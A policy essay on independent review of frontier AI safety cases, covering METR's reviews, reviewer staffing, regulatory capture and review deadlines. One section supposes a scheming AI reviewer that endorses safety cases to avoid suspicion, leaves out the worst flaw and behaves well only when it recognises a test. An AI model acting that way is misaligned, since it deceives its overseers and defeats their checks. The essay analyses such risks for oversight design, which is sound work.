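Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a longer argument about misalignment, the danger that models will pursue goals their developer did not intend. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment throughout their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Another is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain contexts.

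Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. This kind of reassurance doesn't last, because the next model will probably be more capable.

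They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a skilled outside expert would have formed too favourable an impression from the published version alone.

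Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. But the terms allowed Anthropic to block publication, and no one else in the arrangement had a veto. There is no public sign that the criticism changed how Anthropic used the models.

Later reviewers will have better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic had promised this access in September, so it was not a response to the October criticism.

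### Private evidence, public verdict

METR next assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and published its assessment on 5 November. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), from 12 August to 29 October METR received internal training figures and test scores for unreleased models, and talked to researchers who could explain them.

The private evidence made a difference. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said it might plausibly exceed that. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have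 crossed an early warning threshold.

Even with this access, METR's estimate was rough. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run. Knowing how heavily to discount a number like that takes experience of AI research.

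Few outsiders can check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### What criticism without a veto has changed

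METR's reviews have led Anthropic to correct its reports, but the reviews do not appear to have stopped or delayed a release. Most could not have done so, because METR published them after the models were in use.

The clearest change in practice came at OpenAI, which monitors its internal AI agents for signs of misbehaviour. Two researchers from the safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get around this monitoring. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that they found several new vulnerabilities. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained using rewards. By October it was monitoring every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The timing suggests the tests contributed, although OpenAI may have already planned the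 change.

Companies give up less by adding monitoring than by withholding a product. Accidents have led them to make bigger changes than criticism has. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents with misaligned models. Criticism alone seems to work best when it identifies a fault that the company can fix without giving up much.

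### How many people could do this work?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says that METR has about 35 employees and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. Anthropic employs thousands, and Gyges argues that METR could not meaningfully check, or even record, what a company of that size is doing.

The largest public team is probably the UK AI Security Institute, which in 2025 had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. In October 2026, Anthropic took in about that much revenue every half day. The European Commission counted more than 125 people in its AI Office in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office covers much more than frontier models. In the United States, Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that became CAISI. The companies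 have grown since then, and these public bodies may have too.

Governments also pay less than leading developers. In 2025 the standard US federal pay scale went up to $195,200, and the UK institute advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. Leading developers offered experienced researchers more than $300,000, not counting shares.

Still, a reviewer can reject a safety case with fewer people than the company has, because one serious gap is sufficient grounds. Six people working one day a week found several in DeepMind's safety case, and two people found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Accepting a safety case takes more work, because the reviewer has to check all of it. An understaffed body with a veto would be tempted to refuse at the first flaw or to approve things it hadn't examined.

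### What only the companies know

Higher salaries explain only part of the companies' advantage. Few people elsewhere have followed a frontier model through training, seen a test give a misleading result and found out why. Outsiders can read what the companies publish, but Cotra, who works at METR, says these documents are seldom detailed enough to be as helpful as they could be, even to researchers at rival companies. Sharing the details privately is difficult for social and legal reasons. Secrecy therefore hides evidence from current reviewers and also makes new ones harder to train, because they have few complete examples to learn from.

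Reviewers need access to both the model and the developer's records, but METR has often had the model with few of the records. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it through an API, the connection that lets outside software use a model, and received little information from the company. METR gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not find the upper limit of its abilities. METR thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

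In the autumn, by contrast, METR had plenty of records but did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's own scores. A reviewer with a veto would want to rerun at least some of those tests, since a mistake in how the company ran them might not show up in the records.

The ability to compare developers gives outside reviewers one advantage over a company's own experts. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. A reviewer who has seen how four companies monitor their agents can tell when one is doing it badly.

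### Finding more reviewers

Governments could start by paying specialists more. Hiring fifty at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, a quarter of the $100 million in annual funding that the Great American AI Act would have authorised. But even well-paid officials will soon fall behind if they never see unreleased models.

Secondments would help regulators gain the skill to judge safety cases. A developer could lend an engineer to CAISI for a year, though the engineer would expect to return to a company whose models CAISI tests. Officials could instead work inside a developer, as six METR employees now do. Regulators could also borrow safety engineers from nuclear power or aviation and pair them with AI specialists. The review of DeepMind's safety case suggests that such a team can do useful work within three months.

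There are so few frontier developers that a single panel of experts could serve all of them, and perhaps several governments too. The EU's AI Act already provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office. A shared panel would make the most of scarce experts and let them compare companies, but a blind spot common to its members would affect every model. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that members assess questions such as the risks individually before discussing them as a group, which would offer some protection. Companies also don't want their rivals' former employees reading their secrets, so a panel would need either a legal right to see them or the companies' consent.

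Cotra thinks talk of auditors is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and the companies' claims are too imprecise to verify. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then learn from one another, independent scientists could help develop standards, and everyone could tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

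Of these remedies, shared methods would add the most reviewers, because people outside the companies could learn the work from published examples. But the methods would take years to develop, and someone has to judge the models that are ready now. Companies will also keep withholding evidence, sometimes for good reasons. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a developer should at least state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. METR did something similar in November by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

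### Can a model review its own kind?

AI models could do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's August report includes about two pages in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment of misalignment risk. A model can read a long safety case in minutes, look for gaps at every step and repeat the review whenever the developer changes a paragraph.

Its approval is worth little when the question is whether models like it are misaligned. Suppose an honest model would endorse a plausible safety case 95% of the time, and a scheming model would endorse it just as often to avoid suspicion. On Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, the endorsement scores

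(0.95 − 0.95) / (0.95 + 0.95) = 0

so it is worthless as evidence that the model is safe.

An AI model's objections to a safety case are more useful than its approval, because people can check them. If a model points out that a survey counted a missing answer as a "no", anyone with the survey can check, even if they don't trust the model. A scheming model might still leave out the worst flaw, so human reviewers can't treat a short list of objections as a sign that the safety case is sound.

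A regulator could use another developer's model, but that helps only if the two models have different weaknesses. If each misses a certain flaw 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 20% of the time if they always make the same errors. Developers train their models on much of the same text with similar techniques, so the real figure is probably well above 4%. An older, weaker model might be easier to trust, but it might not understand an argument about a much more capable one.

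Regulators could measure how good these reviewers are by planting flaws in old safety cases and counting how many each model finds. This test would expose an incompetent reviewer but might miss a deceptive one, because a model that recognised the test could behave well until the real review. Anthropic's report lists this problem as a limitation of its own tests, since models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

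## What keeps a reviewer independent of companies and politicians?

A reviewer skilled enough to find the weak step in a safety case may still have reasons to overlook it. Capture occurs when a reviewer's judgement comes to favour the interests of the companies under review, or of the people who control the reviewer. It doesn't require corruption. Ball notes that companies often shape rules to suit their business without it.

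### Routes of capture

The simplest way for a company to influence its reviewer is through payment. A company could offer more money for a good result, but a law can forbid that. The hope of repeat business is harder to forbid, because a reviewer knows without being told that a company it fails this year can choose a different reviewer next year.

The prospect of a future job has a similar effect on individuals, including officials no company pays. An official who could earn far more at a frontier developer has a reason not to make enemies there.

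Reviewers also depend on the company for information. The company can withhold evidence, or supply so much that they cannot find the important parts. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases were often padded to justify the invoice and give the document a "thud factor".

The influence of a shared outlook is the hardest to notice, because reviewers who trained with a developer's staff, read the same papers and hope the technology succeeds may accept the same assumptions without feeling pressured. Politicians who appoint, fund or dismiss a reviewer can also influence the verdict, either by ordering a particular one or by letting the reviewer guess which one they want.

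### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on payment comes from India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to get an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

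But the factories chose and paid their auditors. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost an estimated 40,000 rupees (about $800), but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average. At that price, an auditor who took every measurement would usually have lost money.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator, covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 factories to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

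Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

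Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked factories that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Under the old rules, auditors reported a share of readings within the limits that was 29 percentage points higher, across all pollutants, than the share the engineers found. Under the new rules, the gap was about five points. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. This suggests that the rules changed auditors' behaviour and did not merely attract more honest auditors.

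Pollution also fell at factories under the new rules. Six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of factories under the old rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. Part of the difference is due to a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the difference. The reduction was mainly in water pollution at the worst factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

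The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut its power in more than 70% of cases where readings were over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where they were under 1.5 times. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters the strongest reason to clean up.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

The experiment can't show how much each new rule contributed, because every factory in the new system got the whole package. Testing each rule separately would have required many more factories. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay contributed. But the researchers had not randomised the timing, so something else could have changed at the same time.

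The rules also probably depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still make up numbers. With repeat checks alone, factories could still hire auditors known for leniency. Even with random assignment, the old fee would not have covered the cost of taking the measurements.

Gujarat extended the approach across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed price. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the research, academic experts recheck the auditors' work. 3ie credits the reform partly to broad agreement, even among factories and auditors, that the old system wasn't working. American AI companies and their assessors have not reached a similar agreement about their own system.

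The main difficulty in applying the result to AI is that engineers can measure the pollution again, but no instrument can measure whether a safety case is convincing. A second reviewer can rerun a hacking test on a frontier model, so repeat checks would catch invented or careless test results more reliably than they would catch a generous judgement.

Random assignment can work even with only a few licensed assessors, because its purpose is to stop the developer from rewarding leniency with another contract. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business takes time, as it would at an AI developer. The FRONTIER Act would provide for neither random assignment nor these longer terms. Like Gujarat's old system, it would let companies choose their own reviewers and rely heavily on the threat of losing a licence.

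### When Boeing's staff acted for the regulator

In aircraft certification, a reviewer can be even closer to the company than a hired auditor is. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees could determine that parts of a design met the safety rules while Boeing paid their salaries. This arrangement gives the FAA access to engineers who know the aircraft and reduces the number it has to hire.

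Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

According to Good Morning America's account of a congressional investigation, Boeing failed to classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, which drew attention away from it during certification. Business Jet Traveler reports that the investigators also found that an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not tell the FAA. Boeing did not fix the problem, and MCAS activated repeatedly on both flights that crashed.

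The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its managers for a lack of transparency, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". Boeing's representative had the skill and access that outside reviewers of AI usually lack. But the concern stayed within the company, so the FAA could not act on it.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individuals a manufacturer chooses for this work on airliners, and assign its own advisers to communicate with them. Managers who interfere with these individuals can be fined. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The FAA may not delegate certain decisions about critical design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about how pilots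 will react.

These rules reduce the pressure on representatives but don't remove it. An expert panel required by Congress reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, although managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

Boeing has since regained another delegated power, the right to certify that each finished aircraft is fit to fly. The FAA had taken this over for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff did the final checks in alternate weeks. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reported that the two groups reached similar findings, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing certify all of its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again. The FAA certified the design of the MAX 10, a longer version of the 737 MAX, in October, which is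 a separate kind of approval. Ryan (2026) describes the years of delays before it in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

Alternating inspectors is a sensible test, somewhat like the repeat checks in Gujarat. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing the results, so they may have been stricter than usual. Public inspectors can also miss things. A panel flew off a nearly new 737 MAX in January 2024, when the FAA, not Boeing, was giving these aircraft their final approval.

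A government short of AI specialists may be tempted to delegate tests to a developer's staff. If it does, the 2020 law suggests that it should at least approve each person, give them a direct channel to its own experts, penalise managers who interfere, and keep decisions about new hazards for itself.

### Nimrod's independent adviser

The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan had an outside reviewer, the defence technology company QinetiQ, which acted as independent adviser. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third.

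In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that BAE bore substantial responsibility and that QinetiQ, which had endorsed BAE's work without reading its reports, bore a share. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that he criticised QinetiQ's task manager for failing to provide any real independent assurance. The ministry's project team also failed to appoint an independent safety adviser properly and to check BAE's work, according to a summary of the review by Parallel Project Training.

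BAE did not own QinetiQ, so a rule on ownership would not have helped. A shared outlook probably mattered more. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, which made the safety case seem like paperwork. A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, but people who assumed the aircraft was safe did not treat it as a serious warning.

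In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave connected this failure to evidence from the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base were the people best placed to challenge the assumptions in its safety case, but they had taken no part in writing it, and few knew it existed.

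The defence ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and set up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator, though the authority is still part of the ministry. QinetiQ created the post of group safety director in 2010, after an outside review of the criticisms of the company (GovConWire, 2010). These were reasonable reforms, but we can't tell from one accident which of them would have prevented it.

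A reviewer's independence should depend partly on the work it does. Each reviewer could list the documents it read, the tests it repeated and the staff it interviewed, so a reviewer that had read nothing would have to admit that or lie.

### Who influences the standard?

Companies can influence a review before it starts by helping to write the standard. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mostly that regulatory capture would leave AI with no rules, weak rules, or rules that overemphasize some goals. These are opinions about how companies try to gain influence, and they don't measure how often companies succeed.

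*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), analyzed nearly 1,700 public comments on American rules for other industries. It found that businesses influenced the final rules while other commenters did not. Some businesses may have had better information, so their influence alone doesn't prove that the rules got worse.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely when technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and resources are concentrated. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. The article also warns that large companies present their internal practices as "best practices", which competitors with fewer resources or different designs may struggle to follow.

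The scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google shows why it is difficult to keep a reviewer independent of companies. Those companies know a great deal about jailbreaks, but they would also benefit from a scale that rated most jailbreaks as minor. A government could start from their draft and have outside security researchers test it on real jailbreaks before adopting it.

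### Moving between companies and reviewers

Many of the people who review AI developers used to work for them. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety in 2024 at the US institute now called CAISI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the UK institute. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also came from OpenAI.

People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who set up the UK institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

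None of these moves shows that anyone softened a review. Former employees often know where to look for problems, and some leave because they distrust the company. The evidence on AI consists of individual careers like these, which can't show whether reviewers are more lenient toward past or future employers.

Studies of other agencies differ on whether officials who may later take private jobs are more lenient toward companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by deHaan and colleagues found signs that the prospect of private work encouraged tougher enforcement by lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who could impress future employers by winning cases.

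The difference may depend on what employers are hiring for. A law firm that defends companies against the government wants a lawyer who can fight hard. A developer might value a reviewer's skill at finding dangerous flaws, but also their friends in government.

One remedy is a cooling-off period, during which former reviewers may not work for companies whose models they judged. This could discourage good candidates from becoming reviewers unless the government pays them while they wait. If ten reviewers left each year, paying each of them $300,000 for a year's wait would cost $3 million annually. That is affordable, but the government would also lose the chance to recruit specialists who want only a short break from industry. A cheaper rule would make reviewers sell their shares in AI developers, disclose any job talks, and withdraw from cases involving former or prospective employers. But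 with only a handful of developers, an agency might run out of people free to review a particular one.

### Protection from political orders

A public reviewer that took no money from developers could still take orders from a president or minister. A government might want to punish an opponent, as some suspected when the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. It might also want to rush the approval of a national champion's model to beat a foreign rival. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain moved offshore safety out of a department with a similar conflict of interest.

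An official with a fixed term can refuse an improper order and keep the job, but only if the law limits dismissal and the courts enforce the limit. Members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve five-year terms, but President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, about four years before his term was due to end.

Publishing the reasons for a decision lets others check whether the evidence supports it, though officials can still make political decisions. Outsiders could not make that check for Fable 5. Some evidence about hacking or biological weapons would have to stay secret, but an authority could publish the standard and its conclusions and show the rest to a court or a legislative committee.

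An even-handed standard would let outsiders compare decisions. If officials restricted a model because of a jailbreak, they could be required to try the same jailbreak on every other model of similar ability within, say, two weeks, and explain any difference in treatment. Anthropic ran a similar comparison after the suspension, but a company is a poor judge of whether it was treated fairly.

Separate funding would stop politicians from punishing a reviewer by cutting its budget. A compulsory levy of $20 million a year on each of five developers could raise $100 million a year. Each developer's share would equal about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its October 2026 rate. But the reviewer could become dependent on industry instead. The US Food and Drug Administration gets much of its money from drug companies' fees, and Congress must renew the fee programme every five years, after the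 agency has negotiated with the industry. Developers would have less to bargain with if the law fixed the levy in advance and the money went into a common pool.

All these protections reduce democratic accountability. A reviewer whom politicians can't dismiss, overrule or underfund may apply an unreasonable limit on risk for years, and voters will have nobody they can remove. The protections also make it harder for politicians to reform an agency that companies have captured. Ball is right that industry influence is only one of the dangers of a central AI regulator.

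Under British law, ministers may direct the Health and Safety Executive on general policy but may not tell it how to enforce the law in a particular case. If AI were regulated the same way, elected politicians would set the acceptable level of risk, and specialists would decide whether each model met it. If politicians also needed a power to overrule the specialists in an emergency, the law could require them to use it openly and defend their reasons before the legislature. This would keep the risk limit under democratic control while preventing ministers from quietly choosing which companies pass.

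### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

| Route of capture | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Flat fees from a central pool | Randomised trial in Gujarat, as part of a package |
| Hope of repeat business | Random assignment of reviewers | Same trial and package |
| Future jobs | Cooling-off periods, disclosure, withdrawal from cases | Studies of job moves disagree; no trial on AI reviewers |
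| Dependence on company information | Repeat checks, direct access to staff | Repeat checks tried in Gujarat; access rules rest on cases such as Boeing |
| Shared outlook | Reviewers from other fields, a team that argues the opposite case | Case studies only |
| Political orders | Fixed terms, published reasons, equal standards, separate funding | Experience of other agencies, with mixed results |

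Only the Gujarat package has had a randomised trial, and its auditors were measuring pollution, not judging arguments. Before writing a law on AI assessors, governments could run a test closer to safety case review. They could give several teams the same safety case with flaws planted in it. The developer would choose and pay half the teams, while the government would assign the others and pay them from a pool. If the second group reported many more of the flaws, legislators would have direct evidence against letting developers hire their own reviewers.

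## How long should a review take, and what if it is not finished?

Even a skilled and independent reviewer needs time, and frontier developers leave little between models. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that Anthropic announced Mythos in early April 2026 and declared it too dangerous to release publicly. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed on 9 June, about nine weeks later. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first partners on 26 June and released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later, on 3 September.

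A reviewer who spent three months on each model would often still be working on one when the developer launched the next. Reviews can overlap, but a late verdict may concern a model that most customers have stopped using. Most American proposals therefore allow a few weeks. They also need a default rule for whether the developer may release the model if the reviewer misses the deadline.

### Windows on offer

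Under the text of Executive Order 14409 in the Federal Register, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. The Journal (2026) incorrectly described them as a period of vetting before public release.

An earlier draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that lobbying led to the shorter period. The final figure looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long the tests take.

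Senator Warner's July bill would give the NSA at least 21 days for its review. King & Spalding note that the bill doesn't specify what happens if the NSA needs longer. Since release doesn't depend on the results, the developer could presumably release the model before the review is finished.

Under the text published by the U.S. Senate, a developer that broke the access rule would be fined for each day its model was available without the NSA's guidance, and the bill sets no deadline for the NSA to issue that guidance. Read literally, this means that if the NSA were slow, a developer that had complied late would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model stayed available, while one that had complied on time would owe nothing.

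The 45 days that Roll Call reported for Warner's September bill are about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-5.6 and Astra.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation, but OpenAI does not suggest how long it should be. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

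Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes no fixed window for review. Developers would regularly engage an independent evaluator, and a government agency could find a violation if the evaluator lacked the time or access to do the job properly. One possible penalty is a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem. The threat of a ban gives developers a reason to start the review early, but the agency might discover a rushed review only after the model was in use.

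| Arrangement | Time for review | If the review is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Developer may go ahead |
| Warner's July bill | At least 21 days before release | Not addressed; release does not depend on the results |
| Warner's September bill | At least 45 days before release | Unclear |
| OpenAI's proposal | A period for Congress to set | Developer may release without penalty |
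| Anthropic's framework | Enough for a sound evaluation | Possible penalties later |
| EU Code of Practice | None before release | Developer may go ahead |

### When silence means yes

If a developer may start selling its model once the deadline passes, even if the review is unfinished, it gains from any delay in the review. It can cause delay by answering questions slowly or by sending the most important test results in the last week. It can also benefit from delay it didn't cause, for example if the reviewer is busy with models that three other companies submitted in the same month.

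*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) is a commentary on OpenAI's proposal, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. One of its main objections is that a model would go through automatically if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan would rather give CAISI a limited extension.

The objection is right, but the default rule matters less in OpenAI's proposal than it would elsewhere, because CAISI couldn't block a model even after finishing its work. The public would lose the evaluation, along with the developer's duty to publish the findings and explain its response to them. The same rule would be much more serious if the reviewer had a veto, since a model could then be approved only because the reviewer lacked the staff to finish in time.

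If models could be released whenever their reviews were unfinished, a disproportionate number of those released would also be ones that worried the reviewer. A reviewer can finish quickly with a weak model that fails every test for dangerous capabilities, but a model with puzzling results takes longer.

A determined official can sometimes get around such a rule. The 1938 drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to object to a new drug, but the clock restarted each time the reviewer found the application incomplete. Frances Kelsey used these restarts to keep thalidomide off the market, but that outcome depended on one reviewer's stubbornness.

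### When silence means no

If the developer cannot release its model until the reviewer decides, delay hurts the developer, which gives it a strong reason to submit a complete safety case early. Delay also benefits rivals whose models are already on sale. If a new model would take $10 million a day in sales from a competitor, each month without a decision is worth $300 million to that competitor, which might encourage it to send the reviewer objections to look into.

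Officials can also gain from an unfinished review. An official who fears blame for a disaster can leave the review open to avoid both approving a risky model and having to defend a refusal. A politician can use the delay to extract concessions. A refusal at least gives the developer reasons it can answer or challenge, but a review that never ends may give it nothing to appeal.

The controls on Fable 5 raised this concern, although they came after release. Nobody outside the talks could tell in advance that the controls would last eighteen days. In their August letter, published by Sen. Warner's office, the five senators asked the administration to set out "timelines for decision" and the other procedures for affected companies.

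An unfinished review should count as a rejection only if the reviewer has a deadline and faces some consequence for missing it. For example, the law could require the head of the agency to explain each late decision to Congress, or it could let the developer ask a court to order a decision by a certain date, which would not require the court to judge whether the model was safe.

American drug regulation uses both default rules. A company may begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after submitting its plans unless the FDA stops it, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. A trial exposes a limited number of people under medical supervision, so it is tolerable if the FDA occasionally misses a problem. The same reasoning would support letting a developer give a frontier model to fifty vetted organisations if the reviewer has not objected by the deadline, but requiring approval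 before the developer releases it to everyone.

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

The FDA's experience also suggests that a deadline can affect reviewers' decisions even if missing it doesn't lead to automatic approval. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviewing drugs, and in return the agency promised to act on most applications by set dates, with a refusal counting as action.

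*U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians, reports that the median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the new law. The share of drugs the agency eventually approved rose from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000. Better applications and more lenient reviewers could each explain some of that increase.

*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* summarises research by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues, who found that FDA approvals bunched just before review deadlines and that this timing was associated with more safety problems once the drugs were on sale. In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, they estimated that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal as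 drugs approved at other times. The estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because companies withdraw few drugs for safety reasons.

In a letter to the journal, FDA staff argued that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records didn't support the finding. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and stood by their conclusion. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt et al., 2005) had looked for harm from the 1992 law as a whole and found no significant difference between the shares of drugs withdrawn for safety before and after it.

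Both findings could be true, because faster review might do no harm on average while a last-minute rush does. The bunching could also occur because difficult applications take longest and so are more likely to reach the deadline. These applications are perhaps also more likely to cause trouble later, however carefully the reviewers work. The evidence justifies watching for the same pattern in AI, but it does not show that deadlines make approvals unsafe. An AI authority could make this easy to check by publishing the date it received each safety case, the deadline and the date it decided.

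### How many reviewers would it take?

Whether an authority meets its deadlines depends mostly on how much work arrives and how many people it has. Suppose five developers each make six releases a year that need a review. That makes 30 reviews. If each takes three months, or a quarter of a year, the average number open at any time is

30 × 0.25 = 7.5

If each review also takes four person-months of work, roughly what the outside team spent on Google DeepMind's safety case, the total is 120 person-months a year, or full-time work for ten people.

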